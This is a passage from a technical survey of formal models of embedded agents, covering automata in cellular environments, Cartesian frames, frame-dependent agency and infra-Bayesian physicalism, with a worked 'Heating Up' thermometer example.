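In each of these models, the value of a policy depends on actions and percepts and has no term for the time, energy or memory that a program uses. In the Heating Up game, an embedded predictive agent could learn from experience that no prize follows when it sends X. But it couldn't represent that a program with the same policy and a stored answer would have stayed cool, because it would assign both programs the same value.

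Penalizing each computing step would make little sense for these ideal agents, because they need unlimited computation. According to the November 2025 work, further reasoning would be redundant for an ideal agent, whose predictions already take all available evidence into account. Extra reasoning helps only when the predictions are imperfect, as they are in any real system. Orseau and Ring's models cover cases where the agent or its environment changes the agent's policy, but the November 2025 work sets these aside.

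In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2015) proposes agents with models of themselves that could evaluate an increase in their own computing resources. This comes closer to accounting for resource use, since an agent that knows the value of extra computing can weigh it against the drawbacks. But the benefit of having more computing power is different from the harm that using it might do, such as triggering a thermometer.

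### An automaton in a universal, local environment

*The World Is Bigger!* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) also models an agent that the environment computes, but adds assumptions that Orseau and Ring did not make. The environment must be universal, meaning that it can run any algorithm, and local, meaning that each cell's next state depends only on a limited set of nearby cells, under the same rule everywhere. The Game of Life meets both conditions.

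The agent is an automaton (a machine with a limited number of internal states) that occupies some of the cells. Some of these cells hold its input, others its output, and the rest its internal state. At each step, the agent reads the input, produces an output and updates its internal state. One such step may take several steps of the environment.

Locality lets Lewandowski and colleagues state exactly when the inputs form a complete boundary. Suppose one step of the automaton takes *k* steps of the environment. The input cells must then be exactly the cells that, together with the automaton's own internal cells, determine its internal state *k* steps later:

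$$b^k(\Theta) = X$$

Here Θ is the set of internal cells, *X* is the set of input cells, and *b*<sup>*k*</sup> gives the cells that can influence Θ within *k* steps.

In the Game of Life, influence travels at most one cell per step. If the internal cells form a 10 by 10 square, the 44 cells surrounding the square can affect it within one step. If the automaton needs ten steps to process an input, 800 outside cells can affect it in that time, and all of them must count as input. If the modeller lists only the nearest 44, a pattern from farther away could alter the automaton's memory during processing.

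Lewandowski and colleagues prove that, when the condition holds, the automaton is equivalent to an agent that has a memory and a policy and observes only part of its environment. The usual loop of actions and observations then describes an agent that the environment computes. In this case, a modeller can embed the agent in the environment and still have a formal boundary between them.

The condition guarantees that nothing affects the automaton's internal state except through its inputs, but not that the automaton affects the environment only through its outputs. In the Game of Life, neighbouring cells affect each other, so every internal cell at the edge of the square can change the cells next to it, including ones that aren't listed as outputs. Two automata with the same outputs can therefore have different effects, like the busy and idle programs in the Heating Up game. The proof still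 works because the environment's state includes all the cells, even the automaton's internal ones.

### Limited capacity

Lewandowski and colleagues also prove that their agent has limited capacity, however large it is. It has finitely many internal states, while the environment has no such limit. For example, an automaton with ten internal cells, each live or dead, has 1,024 possible states. If its input never changes, it must return to an earlier state within 1,024 steps and then repeat itself. The agent can't be arbitrarily small either, so it can't observe the finest details of its environment. It may also miss fast changes, because each of its steps may take several steps of the environment.

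The designer of AIXI-*tl* chooses its limits on computation time and program length, but when the environment computes the agent, these limits follow from the agent's place in the environment, as they do in Orseau and Ring's third model. The limits cap the agent's capacity without rewarding it for using less, so an automaton gains nothing for leaving most of its memory unused.

Lewandowski and colleagues then propose a goal that requires no external reward, which they call interactivity:

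$$I_T = K(b_{t:t+T-1}) - K(b_{t:t+T-1} \mid b_{0:t-1})$$

The sequence *b* records the agent's inputs and outputs. The left-hand term is the length of the shortest program that produces the next *T* entries from nothing, and the right-hand term is the length of the shortest one that produces them from a record of the past. Interactivity is therefore high when future behaviour is complex but predictable from past behaviour.

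If the next 1,000 bits of behaviour are all zeros, both programs are very short and interactivity is close to 0. If the bits are random and unrelated to the past, both programs need about 1,000 bits, and the difference is again close to 0. If the agent keeps repeating the same random 1,000-bit recording, the program without access to the past needs about 1,000 bits, but the one with access might need only 10, so interactivity is about 990.

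Lewandowski and colleagues suggest that interactivity measures how well an agent can keep adapting, though they call this claim speculative. The recording is a problem for this claim, since repeating a recording is not adapting. Their proof that an agent does worse if it stops learning doesn't exclude this case, because they count any update to an automaton's internal state as learning, including keeping track of the position in a recording.

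The highest interactivity an automaton can reach provably rises with its capacity *C*. It is at most *C* plus a constant and at least some fraction of *C* minus a constant.

### Linear and nonlinear networks

Nobody can compute interactivity exactly, because no general method finds the shortest program for a sequence. For their experiment, Lewandowski and colleagues replaced it with a difference between prediction errors. One copy of a predictor stays frozen while another keeps learning, and both predict the agent's future behaviour. If the frozen copy's errors add up to 5 and the learning copy's to 2, the score is 3. The agent scores well when the frozen copy predicts its behaviour poorly but the other copy quickly learns to predict it.

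The agent in the experiment observed only its own actions, each a list of 1,000 numbers. A neural network with up to four layers took the previous action and produced the next one, and a linear predictor forecast the actions that followed. Before each action, the agent simulated ten steps ahead and adjusted its network to increase the gap between the two copies' errors.

Lewandowski and colleagues compared two kinds of network. In a deep linear network, each layer only multiplies and adds, so all the layers together can compute only what a single layer could. The nonlinear network also set negative values to zero between layers, a standard method that lets a network represent much more complicated functions. The nonlinear network's score collapsed, and its actions had no predictable structure. The linear network kept its score up by producing a slowly changing wave, which a fixed predictor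 could follow for a short time but not indefinitely. Making the linear network wider helped a little, and making it deeper helped much more.

The difference may reflect the difficulty of training as much as any limit on nonlinear networks. With four layers and ten simulated steps, each adjustment had to pass through the equivalent of 40 layers. Lewandowski and colleagues say the resulting instability could explain part of the difference.

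The experiment also doesn't test what happens when an environment computes the agent. The networks ran on ordinary computers, with no cellular automaton or other external environment involved. The score depended on the actions and on how well the predictor learned them, not on the resources the network used to produce them.

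## Frameworks without a fixed output channel

Orseau and Ring's third model accounts for heat but does not represent an agent's choices after the first step. Two other frameworks also start from the world but do represent these choices. Cartesian frames describe an agent by its options and the worlds they lead to, without designating any of these as outputs. In infra-Bayesian physicalism, an agent influences the world to the extent that physical facts depend on what its program computes.

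### Options, environments and worlds

The researcher Scott Garrabrant introduced Cartesian frames in 2020. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* (2020) criticizes older models for assuming a "simple, stable input-output relation" between agent and environment. An agent in a Cartesian frame has no inputs or outputs, and it needn't be an object that persists over time. A frame has three parts, which Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021), in *Cartesian Frames*, write as

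$$C = (A, E, \cdot)$$

*A* is the set of the agent's options, and *E* is the set of the environment's options. The dot is a function that takes one option from each set and returns a world, *a* · *e*. A small frame can be written as a table with a row for each agent option, a column for each environment option, and one world in each cell. The worlds can be as detailed as the modeller likes, or just numbers that measure how good each outcome is.

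In the Heating Up game, where a hot computer makes the box destroy its prizes, the number of prizes can stand for the world. Suppose the agent's computer has no stored answer to the hash, so it has to get hot before it can send X. The environment's options are to have the thermometer on or off. With outputs as rows, the table is:

| Output | Thermometer on | Thermometer off |
|---|---|---|
| P | 1 or 0 | 1 |
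| X | 0 | 10 |

This table isn't a Cartesian frame, because one cell contains two numbers, depending on whether the agent reverses the hash before it sends P. With programs as rows, every cell has one value:

| Program | Thermometer on | Thermometer off |
|---|---|---|
| Waits, then sends P | 1 | 1 |
| Reverses the hash, then sends P | 0 | 1 |
| Reverses the hash, then sends X | 0 | 10 |

### What an agent can ensure, prevent and observe

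A set of worlds *S* can represent any event, such as "the agent gets at least one prize". Garrabrant's slides on *Cartesian Frames* (2020) define what an agent can ensure and prevent:

$$\text{Ensure}(C) = \{S \subseteq W : \exists a \in A,\ \forall e \in E,\ a \cdot e \in S\}$$

$$\text{Prevent}(C) = \{S \subseteq W : \exists a \in A,\ \forall e \in E,\ a \cdot e \notin S\}$$

Here *W* is the set of all worlds. The agent can ensure *S* if some row has all its cells in *S*, and can prevent *S* if some row has no cells in *S*. If it can do both, it controls *S*.

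In the second table, the agent can ensure at least one prize by waiting and sending P. It can't prevent getting at least one prize, because every row contains a 1 or a 10. It controls whether it gets exactly one prize, since the first program ensures this and the third prevents it. If the worlds also record the computer's temperature, the agent also controls whether the computer gets hot. Garrabrant compares controllable events to outputs, but the modeller reads these events off the table and doesn't have to list heat as an output in advance.

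The framework defines observation without an input. An agent observes an event if it can make its behaviour depend on whether the event happens. More exactly, Garrabrant requires the agent to have every conditional policy. For any two of its options, it must have an option that gives the same world as the first whenever the event happens and the same world as the second whenever it doesn't.

Suppose each world also records whether the thermometer is on. None of the three programs gets 1 prize when the thermometer is on and 10 when it is off, so the agent can't observe the thermometer. If a lamp shows whether the thermometer is on, the computer can run nine programs, one for each way of pairing a behaviour for "on" with a behaviour for "off", so the agent can observe the thermometer. One of these programs sends P when the thermometer is on and computes X when it is off.

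These definitions imply that no agent can both control and observe the same event, as long as the environment has at least one option. If an agent controlled and observed its computer's heat, it would have a program that keeps the computer cool whenever the computer gets hot and heats it whenever it stays cool, which is impossible. In this sense the table separates what the agent affects from what it responds to, a separation that older models assume.

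### Recovering the output channel

If the thermometer is always off, only the right-hand column remains, and both programs that send P have the same row. Garrabrant and colleagues treat options with identical rows as the same act and delete the duplicates. That leaves two rows, which the modeller can label P and X.

She can therefore use outputs as rows exactly when all programs that send the same output have identical rows. Whether they do depends on how much detail the worlds contain. If each world records the temperature as well as the prizes, the two P programs have different rows again, even with the thermometer off. Garrabrant and colleagues describe how to group detailed worlds into coarser ones, which can make different rows identical. Wentworth's account of noise suggests when such grouping is reasonable, since distant observers often can't detect the differences it removes.

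When the thermometer can be on, the modeller can still use outputs as rows if she lets the environment choose the program. Garrabrant and colleagues call this externalizing. Their example is a team member who chooses only her own action, so that her teammates' choices become part of her environment. In the Heating Up game, the agent chooses P or X, and the environment determines how the computer produces it. Without duplicate columns, the table is:

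| Output | Thermometer on, P sent directly | Thermometer on, P sent after hashing | Thermometer off |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| X | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Every cell now has one value, and no cell relies on an impossible pair such as (X, cool). But the agent can no longer guarantee itself a prize, because each row contains a 0. In this table, the agent's own hashing is something it has to allow for but can't choose.

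### Where the options come from

Garrabrant and colleagues assume that an agent can choose freely among its options, but they don't explain how to identify those options. In the Heating Up game, if the computer had stored the answer to the hash, the table would have another row, for a program that gets 10 prizes whether or not the thermometer is on. Whether to include that row therefore depends on what is in the computer's memory. Bounded optimality supplies one possible set of rows, all the programs a particular machine can run, but that set suits a programmer better than a program that is already running.

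The framework also has the difficulty Soares found in scoring an embedded agent. In a deterministic universe, only one cell of the table happens, so the modeller has to supply the others. The table describes choice from the agent's point of view, and it embeds the agent only in the sense that the agent's options lead to whole worlds.

Cartesian frames can represent some changes in an agent's options. If the programmer deletes the code that reverses the hash, the second and third rows disappear, and the remaining agent is a "subagent" of the original. Garrabrant and colleagues model commitments in this way. They haven't yet added probabilities over the environment's options, so the framework alone can't determine whether to compute X. Computing X does better on average than sending P directly if the thermometer is off more than 10 percent of the time, but a modeller has to find out how often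 it is off from another source.

### Whether the choice of frame is arbitrary

A modeller also has to decide which part of the world to call the agent. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that nobody can say whether a system is an agent without making several such decisions first. They call these decisions a reference frame, which is broader than a Cartesian frame and has no mathematical definition so far. It consists of:

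- a boundary between the system and its surroundings;
- a way to tell whether the system causes its own actions, such as a choice of causal variables;
- a principle for deciding whether it is meaningfully pursuing a goal;
- a rule for which changes in its behaviour count as adapting.

The boundary between agent and environment can be hard to place even in an ordinary learning program that processes its observations with a neural network. The agent could include the whole network and the random number generator, or just the network's last few layers. Abel and colleagues cite a result by Nan Jiang that quantities such as the agent's best policy can change with this choice.

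Goals are hard to pin down because any behaviour fits some goal. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees can be described as having the goal of 20 degrees. A reward that is always zero also fits everything a system does, since no other action would have earned more. Whether a system adapts also depends on the observer's standard. A heater with the rule "heat if below 20, otherwise off" adapts if any change in output counts, but an observer could also say that it doesn't adapt because its rule never changes.

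One might object that moving the boundary only picks out a different system, and so doesn't make agency relative. Abel and colleagues reply that their argument doesn't depend on the boundary alone, because the other three properties also require a frame.

They describe the choice of frame as arbitrary and leave open which principles should guide it. "Arbitrary" seems too strong for the choice of boundary once the modeller has decided what to record about the world. If she records the prizes in the Heating Up game and the thermometer can be on, she can't treat the output as the agent's whole contribution and ignore how the computer produced it. She can still choose between the table with programs as rows and the table that externalizes the hashing.

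### Which programs the universe runs

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel published infra-Bayesian physicalism in late 2021, and an episode of the podcast AXRP, *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), discusses it. They mainly wanted to fix a flaw in agents like AIXI, which describe the world in terms of their own percepts. For such an agent, "all the pixels of my camera have the same colour" is a simple event, so the hypothesis that physics changes whenever it happens is only slightly more complex than ordinary physics. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) gives the example of a uniform image that doubles the fine-structure constant, a basic constant of physics. Covering a camera with a towel would produce such an image, but it shouldn't make anyone expect physics to change.

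Kosoy and Appel describe the world without reference to an agent's inputs and outputs. Their agent has joint beliefs about the physical state of the universe and the results of computations, and it may be uncertain about either. They count a program as running in the universe if the physical facts depend on its result.

Suppose a program checks whether a certain large number is prime, and a toy universe contains only a screen. The agent doesn't know the program's answer. In one version of the universe, the screen shows the program's answer. If it shows "yes", a different answer would have produced a different screen, so the program must be running. In another version, the screen always shows "yes". Both answers then fit what is on the screen, and the description doesn't require the program to run.

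The same test applies to ordinary arithmetic. If 7 × 9 could equal 16 or 42 without making any physical difference to a universe, then nobody in that universe has worked out 7 × 9 or arranged 63 objects in a 7 by 9 grid.

The test only works if the agent doesn't already know the result. If the agent is certain that 2 + 2 is 4, only one answer fits any physical state, so every universe counts as running 2 + 2. This raises the question of whether "running" is a fact about the universe or about the agent's knowledge. Kosoy and Appel suggest that it may be partly objective, because an agent that knows a result is itself a physical thing whose state depends on that result, but they haven't turned this into a theorem.

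### The bridge transform

A computational universe γ lists a result for every program under consideration, and φ is a physical state. The bridge transform takes the agent's beliefs about which pairs (γ, φ) are possible and adds a set α, which contains all the computational universes that fit the physical facts. If every member of α gives the same result for a program, the program is running. When beliefs only divide combinations into possible and impossible ones, the rule is:

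$$(\gamma, \alpha, \phi) \text{ is possible} \iff \gamma \in \alpha \text{ and } (\gamma', \phi) \text{ is possible for every } \gamma' \in \alpha$$

So α can contain several answers only if each of them could go with the same physical state. In the toy universe there is one program, and γ is just its answer:

| What the screen shows | Possible sets α | Is the program running? |
|---|---|---|
| The program's answer | {yes} or {no} | Yes |
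| Always "yes" | {yes}, {no} or {yes, no} | Perhaps |

In the second row, {yes, no} means that the program isn't running. But the rule also permits {yes} and {no}, because the program might be running somewhere the description doesn't cover, such as on a calculator in a drawer.

The full definition also covers probabilities. Suppose the screen lights up with probability 0.9 if the answer is "yes" and 0.3 if it is "no". Whatever the answer, the screen is lit with probability at least 0.3 and dark with probability at least 0.1. This shared part adds up to 0.4, and the remaining 0.6 depends on the answer. The bridge transform therefore gives a probability of at most 0.4 that the program isn't running.

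The "infra-Bayesian" part of the name refers to how the agent handles uncertainty. The agent has a set of probability distributions, where a Bayesian agent has only one, and it chooses the policy whose worst expected loss across the set is lowest. It can therefore leave some questions open without assigning them probabilities, something an agent smaller than its world can hardly avoid doing.

### Finding the agent and its influence

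The agent's own code is one of the programs in γ, so the bridge transform can also locate the agent. Suppose the heater's program reads 18 degrees and the room then warms to 20, but would have cooled to 17 if the program had answered "off". Only the answer "heat" fits the later temperature, so the universe is running the program on a reading of 18. If the program never receives a reading of 35, either answer to that reading fits the facts, and the universe needn't run the program on it.

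The agent influences whatever depends on its program's results, so the modeller doesn't have to name the heater's switch as an output channel. If the neighbour's heater runs the same program and gets the same readings, the temperature next door also depends on those results, so the agent's choice influences both rooms.

The agent compares policies by considering the computational universes in which its program gives the answers that each policy recommends. Kosoy and Appel apply this comparison only to genuine memories. If someone starts the program with a forged record of earlier decisions, the agent isn't responsible for what it does given that record, because the universe never ran the program through those decisions.

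In Kosoy and Appel's framework, the usual loop of actions and observations is a special case where a fixed output channel is enough. They show that translating an ordinary environment into the framework preserves the loss of every policy, provided nothing runs the agent's program on inputs it doesn't actually receive. If the agent has a computer, they also assume that the other programs on it are suitably independent of the agent's policy.

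### Goals that include the agent's own thoughts

Kosoy and Appel's agent tries to minimize a loss *L*(γ, α), which depends on the results of programs and on which programs are running. Even a goal about physical objects takes this form. For an agent that wants diamonds, the modeller would write a simulation of a theory of physics in which "diamond" has a clear meaning. The loss would then depend on how much diamond there is in the simulated histories that the universe runs.

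The agent's thoughts can therefore affect its loss without changing any of its actions. Suppose it wants to know how someone would react to severe pain. If it simulates her in enough detail to determine exactly what she would experience, the universe is running that experience, and the loss counts it as if it had happened to a person. If the agent relies on a rule of thumb that pain is unpleasant, many exact reactions remain possible, so the full experience isn't running. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* presents this as a solution to "mindcrime", harm to people whom an agent simulates in its mind. It also warns that an agent too afraid of mindcrime might be unable to learn.

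In Kosoy and Appel's framework, the loss depends on what a program computes, whereas penalties for computing, like those in machine games, usually depend on how much time or memory it uses. Simulating a person in pain would count as harm, but simulating a storm would not, even if both used the same amount of electricity.

*Agents Over Cartesian World Models* (Xu and Hubinger, 2021) assumes a boundary between agent and environment, and sorts goals by whether they concern actions, observations, internal states or external states. In the Heating Up game, an agent might want to send P, to see prizes on its camera, to keep its memory free of simulated people, or to have the prizes themselves. The memory goal can distinguish two programs that send the same actions. But it doesn't make the environment respond to what happens inside the agent, so the box still can't detect heat unless the modeller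 adds heat to the model.

Kosoy and Appel's agent treats a computation the same whether it runs in a human brain, a distant supercomputer or the agent itself. A goal to avoid simulated pain therefore covers all three, whereas Xu and Hubinger's third kind of goal covers only what happens inside the agent.

### The envelope computer

Kosoy and Appel also give their agent a computer, which Kosoy calls the envelope. The agent's orders to run programs on it are actions, and the results come back as observations, so some of the agent's deliberate reasoning becomes part of its policy. Kosoy says that the policy then reflects, in a sense, the agent's "conscious thoughts".

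To specify an agent with an envelope, the modeller must supply the agent's code and the rules that connect orders to results. If the agent orders a check of whether a number is prime, the answer it receives must match the program's real result. Kosoy also wants the universe to have actually run any calculation the agent remembers ordering.

The envelope helps with the Heating Up game. A hypothesis can include a rule that ordering the envelope to reverse the hash heats the computer and destroys the prizes. An agent that sends P without giving that order has a different policy, so it can have a different loss. This is the familiar method of expanding the list of actions, but the added actions are orders the agent can actually give, unlike the pair (X, cool).

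The computation that the agent's code does before it gives an order is harder to include. When the agent compares policies, it varies the program's answers but not how the program computes them. Two programs with the same policy might heat the computer by different amounts, and a physical hypothesis can describe that difference, but comparing policies doesn't let the agent choose the cooler program. Kosoy and Appel also propose a score for source code, based on how few randomly chosen policies would do at least as well in its place. That score compares policies while keeping the program's place in the universe fixed, so it doesn't compare hot and cool ways of computing the same policy.

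### Why more computation can never be bad

In the toy universe, the bridge transform could establish that the prime-checking program was running, but never that it wasn't. Because the agent plans for the worst case, this severely limits what it can want to avoid.

Suppose a button starts a program that isn't otherwise needed to explain anything in the universe. The program runs if the agent presses the button, but it might still be running somewhere if the agent doesn't.

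| What the program simulates | Loss if it runs | Loss if it doesn't | Worst loss after pressing | Worst loss after not pressing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A happy person | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| A person in pain | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The agent has a reason to create the happy person but no reason to avoid creating the person in pain, because its worst case already includes her. If pressing the button also reduced the loss by 1 in some other way, the agent would press it.

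Kosoy and Appel's monotonicity principle requires a loss that never increases when more programs run. They prove that allowing other loss functions adds nothing, because the agent's worst-case evaluation turns them into ones that obey the principle. In the table, this evaluation changes the entry for the absent person in pain from 0 to 5.

Kosoy illustrates the strange consequences of this with an agent that cares only about whether it experiences a red room or a green room. Experiencing neither must be the worst outcome or tied for worst, and experiencing both must be the best or tied for best. The agent can prefer red to green, but it can't prefer non-existence to either. More generally, for an agent that cares only about its own experiences, no outcome is worse than death, and extra copies never make an outcome worse. In Kosoy and Appel's version, the agent's loss is that of its best-off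 copy, so if one copy has a loss of 2 and another has a loss of 9, the agent's loss is 2.

People don't seem to have preferences like these, since they can imagine lives and worlds that they would rather did not exist. Kosoy and Appel acknowledge this and list several possible responses. They think the most plausible is that humans aren't perfect physicalists. Another is that the formalism is wrong. A third is that nobody can be certain what happens after death, so someone who prefers death may be giving some weight to an afterlife. They also consider accepting the principle.

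One suggestion is that an AI that obeyed the monotonicity principle might do less damage than one would expect. If the only alternatives were the destruction of everything and something even worse, it would choose the worse one, but a great deal would already have gone wrong by then. It would also have little reason to create suffering when it could use the same resources to create something valuable. *Infra-Bayesianism naturally leads to the monotonicity principle* strongly rejects this argument.

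That post also argues that the problem goes beyond physicalism. Its argument combines worst-case planning with the assumption that a second identical copy of a suffering person is less bad than the first. An infra-Bayesian agent might assume that every unobserved place, even the inside of a quark, is full of copies of people in pain. Creating one more copy would then add almost nothing to the total badness. If badness grows with the square root of the number of copies, the first copy adds 1, but going from a million copies to a million and one adds only 0.0005. The agent would accept one more copy in pain to give a child an ice cream, because the worst case doesn't contain extra ice creams.

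A reply to the post points out that this requires the agent to treat anything as possibly simulated somewhere. Kosoy and Appel allow for this so that the agent's beliefs stay consistent when it describes the world in more detail. A more detailed description may reveal new computations, and an agent that had already ruled them out would have to reverse itself. The reply concedes that nobody knows whether learning requires this consistency.

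### Removing the principle

*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* presents a "conservative" bridge transform that Kosoy developed to remove the restriction. In simple cases it keeps only the largest possible sets α, so a program runs only if the agent's beliefs give a reason why it must. When the screen always shows "yes", the only set left is {yes, no}, so the prime-checking program isn't running. In the button example, the loss for the person in pain is now 0 if the button isn't pressed, and the agent leaves it alone. An agent with several copies can also care about copies other than the best-off one.

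The conservative version still doesn't let the agent know a program's result unless the program is running. This creates a new difficulty when the screen always shows "yes" and the agent has no idea whether the number is prime. The conservative transform then implies that the program isn't running. But if the agent narrows its beliefs to the single answer "yes", only {yes} remains, so the program counts as running.

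Narrowing the agent's beliefs therefore adds a possibility that the broader beliefs ruled out. The original transform never does this, because it already allows for the program to be running. The new result makes some sense, since an agent that has worked out the answer has presumably run the calculation. But it breaks a property that Kosoy and Appel had expected to matter for learning.

The framework doesn't yet have a theory of learning that could settle the matter. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* calls this the biggest remaining gap, because without such a theory nobody can prove how much an agent would lose while it learned about its world. Kosoy expects that part of the monotonicity principle will remain in any such theory. An agent can learn that a program is running by finding something that depends on it, but it would have to check everywhere to be confident that a program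 isn't running.
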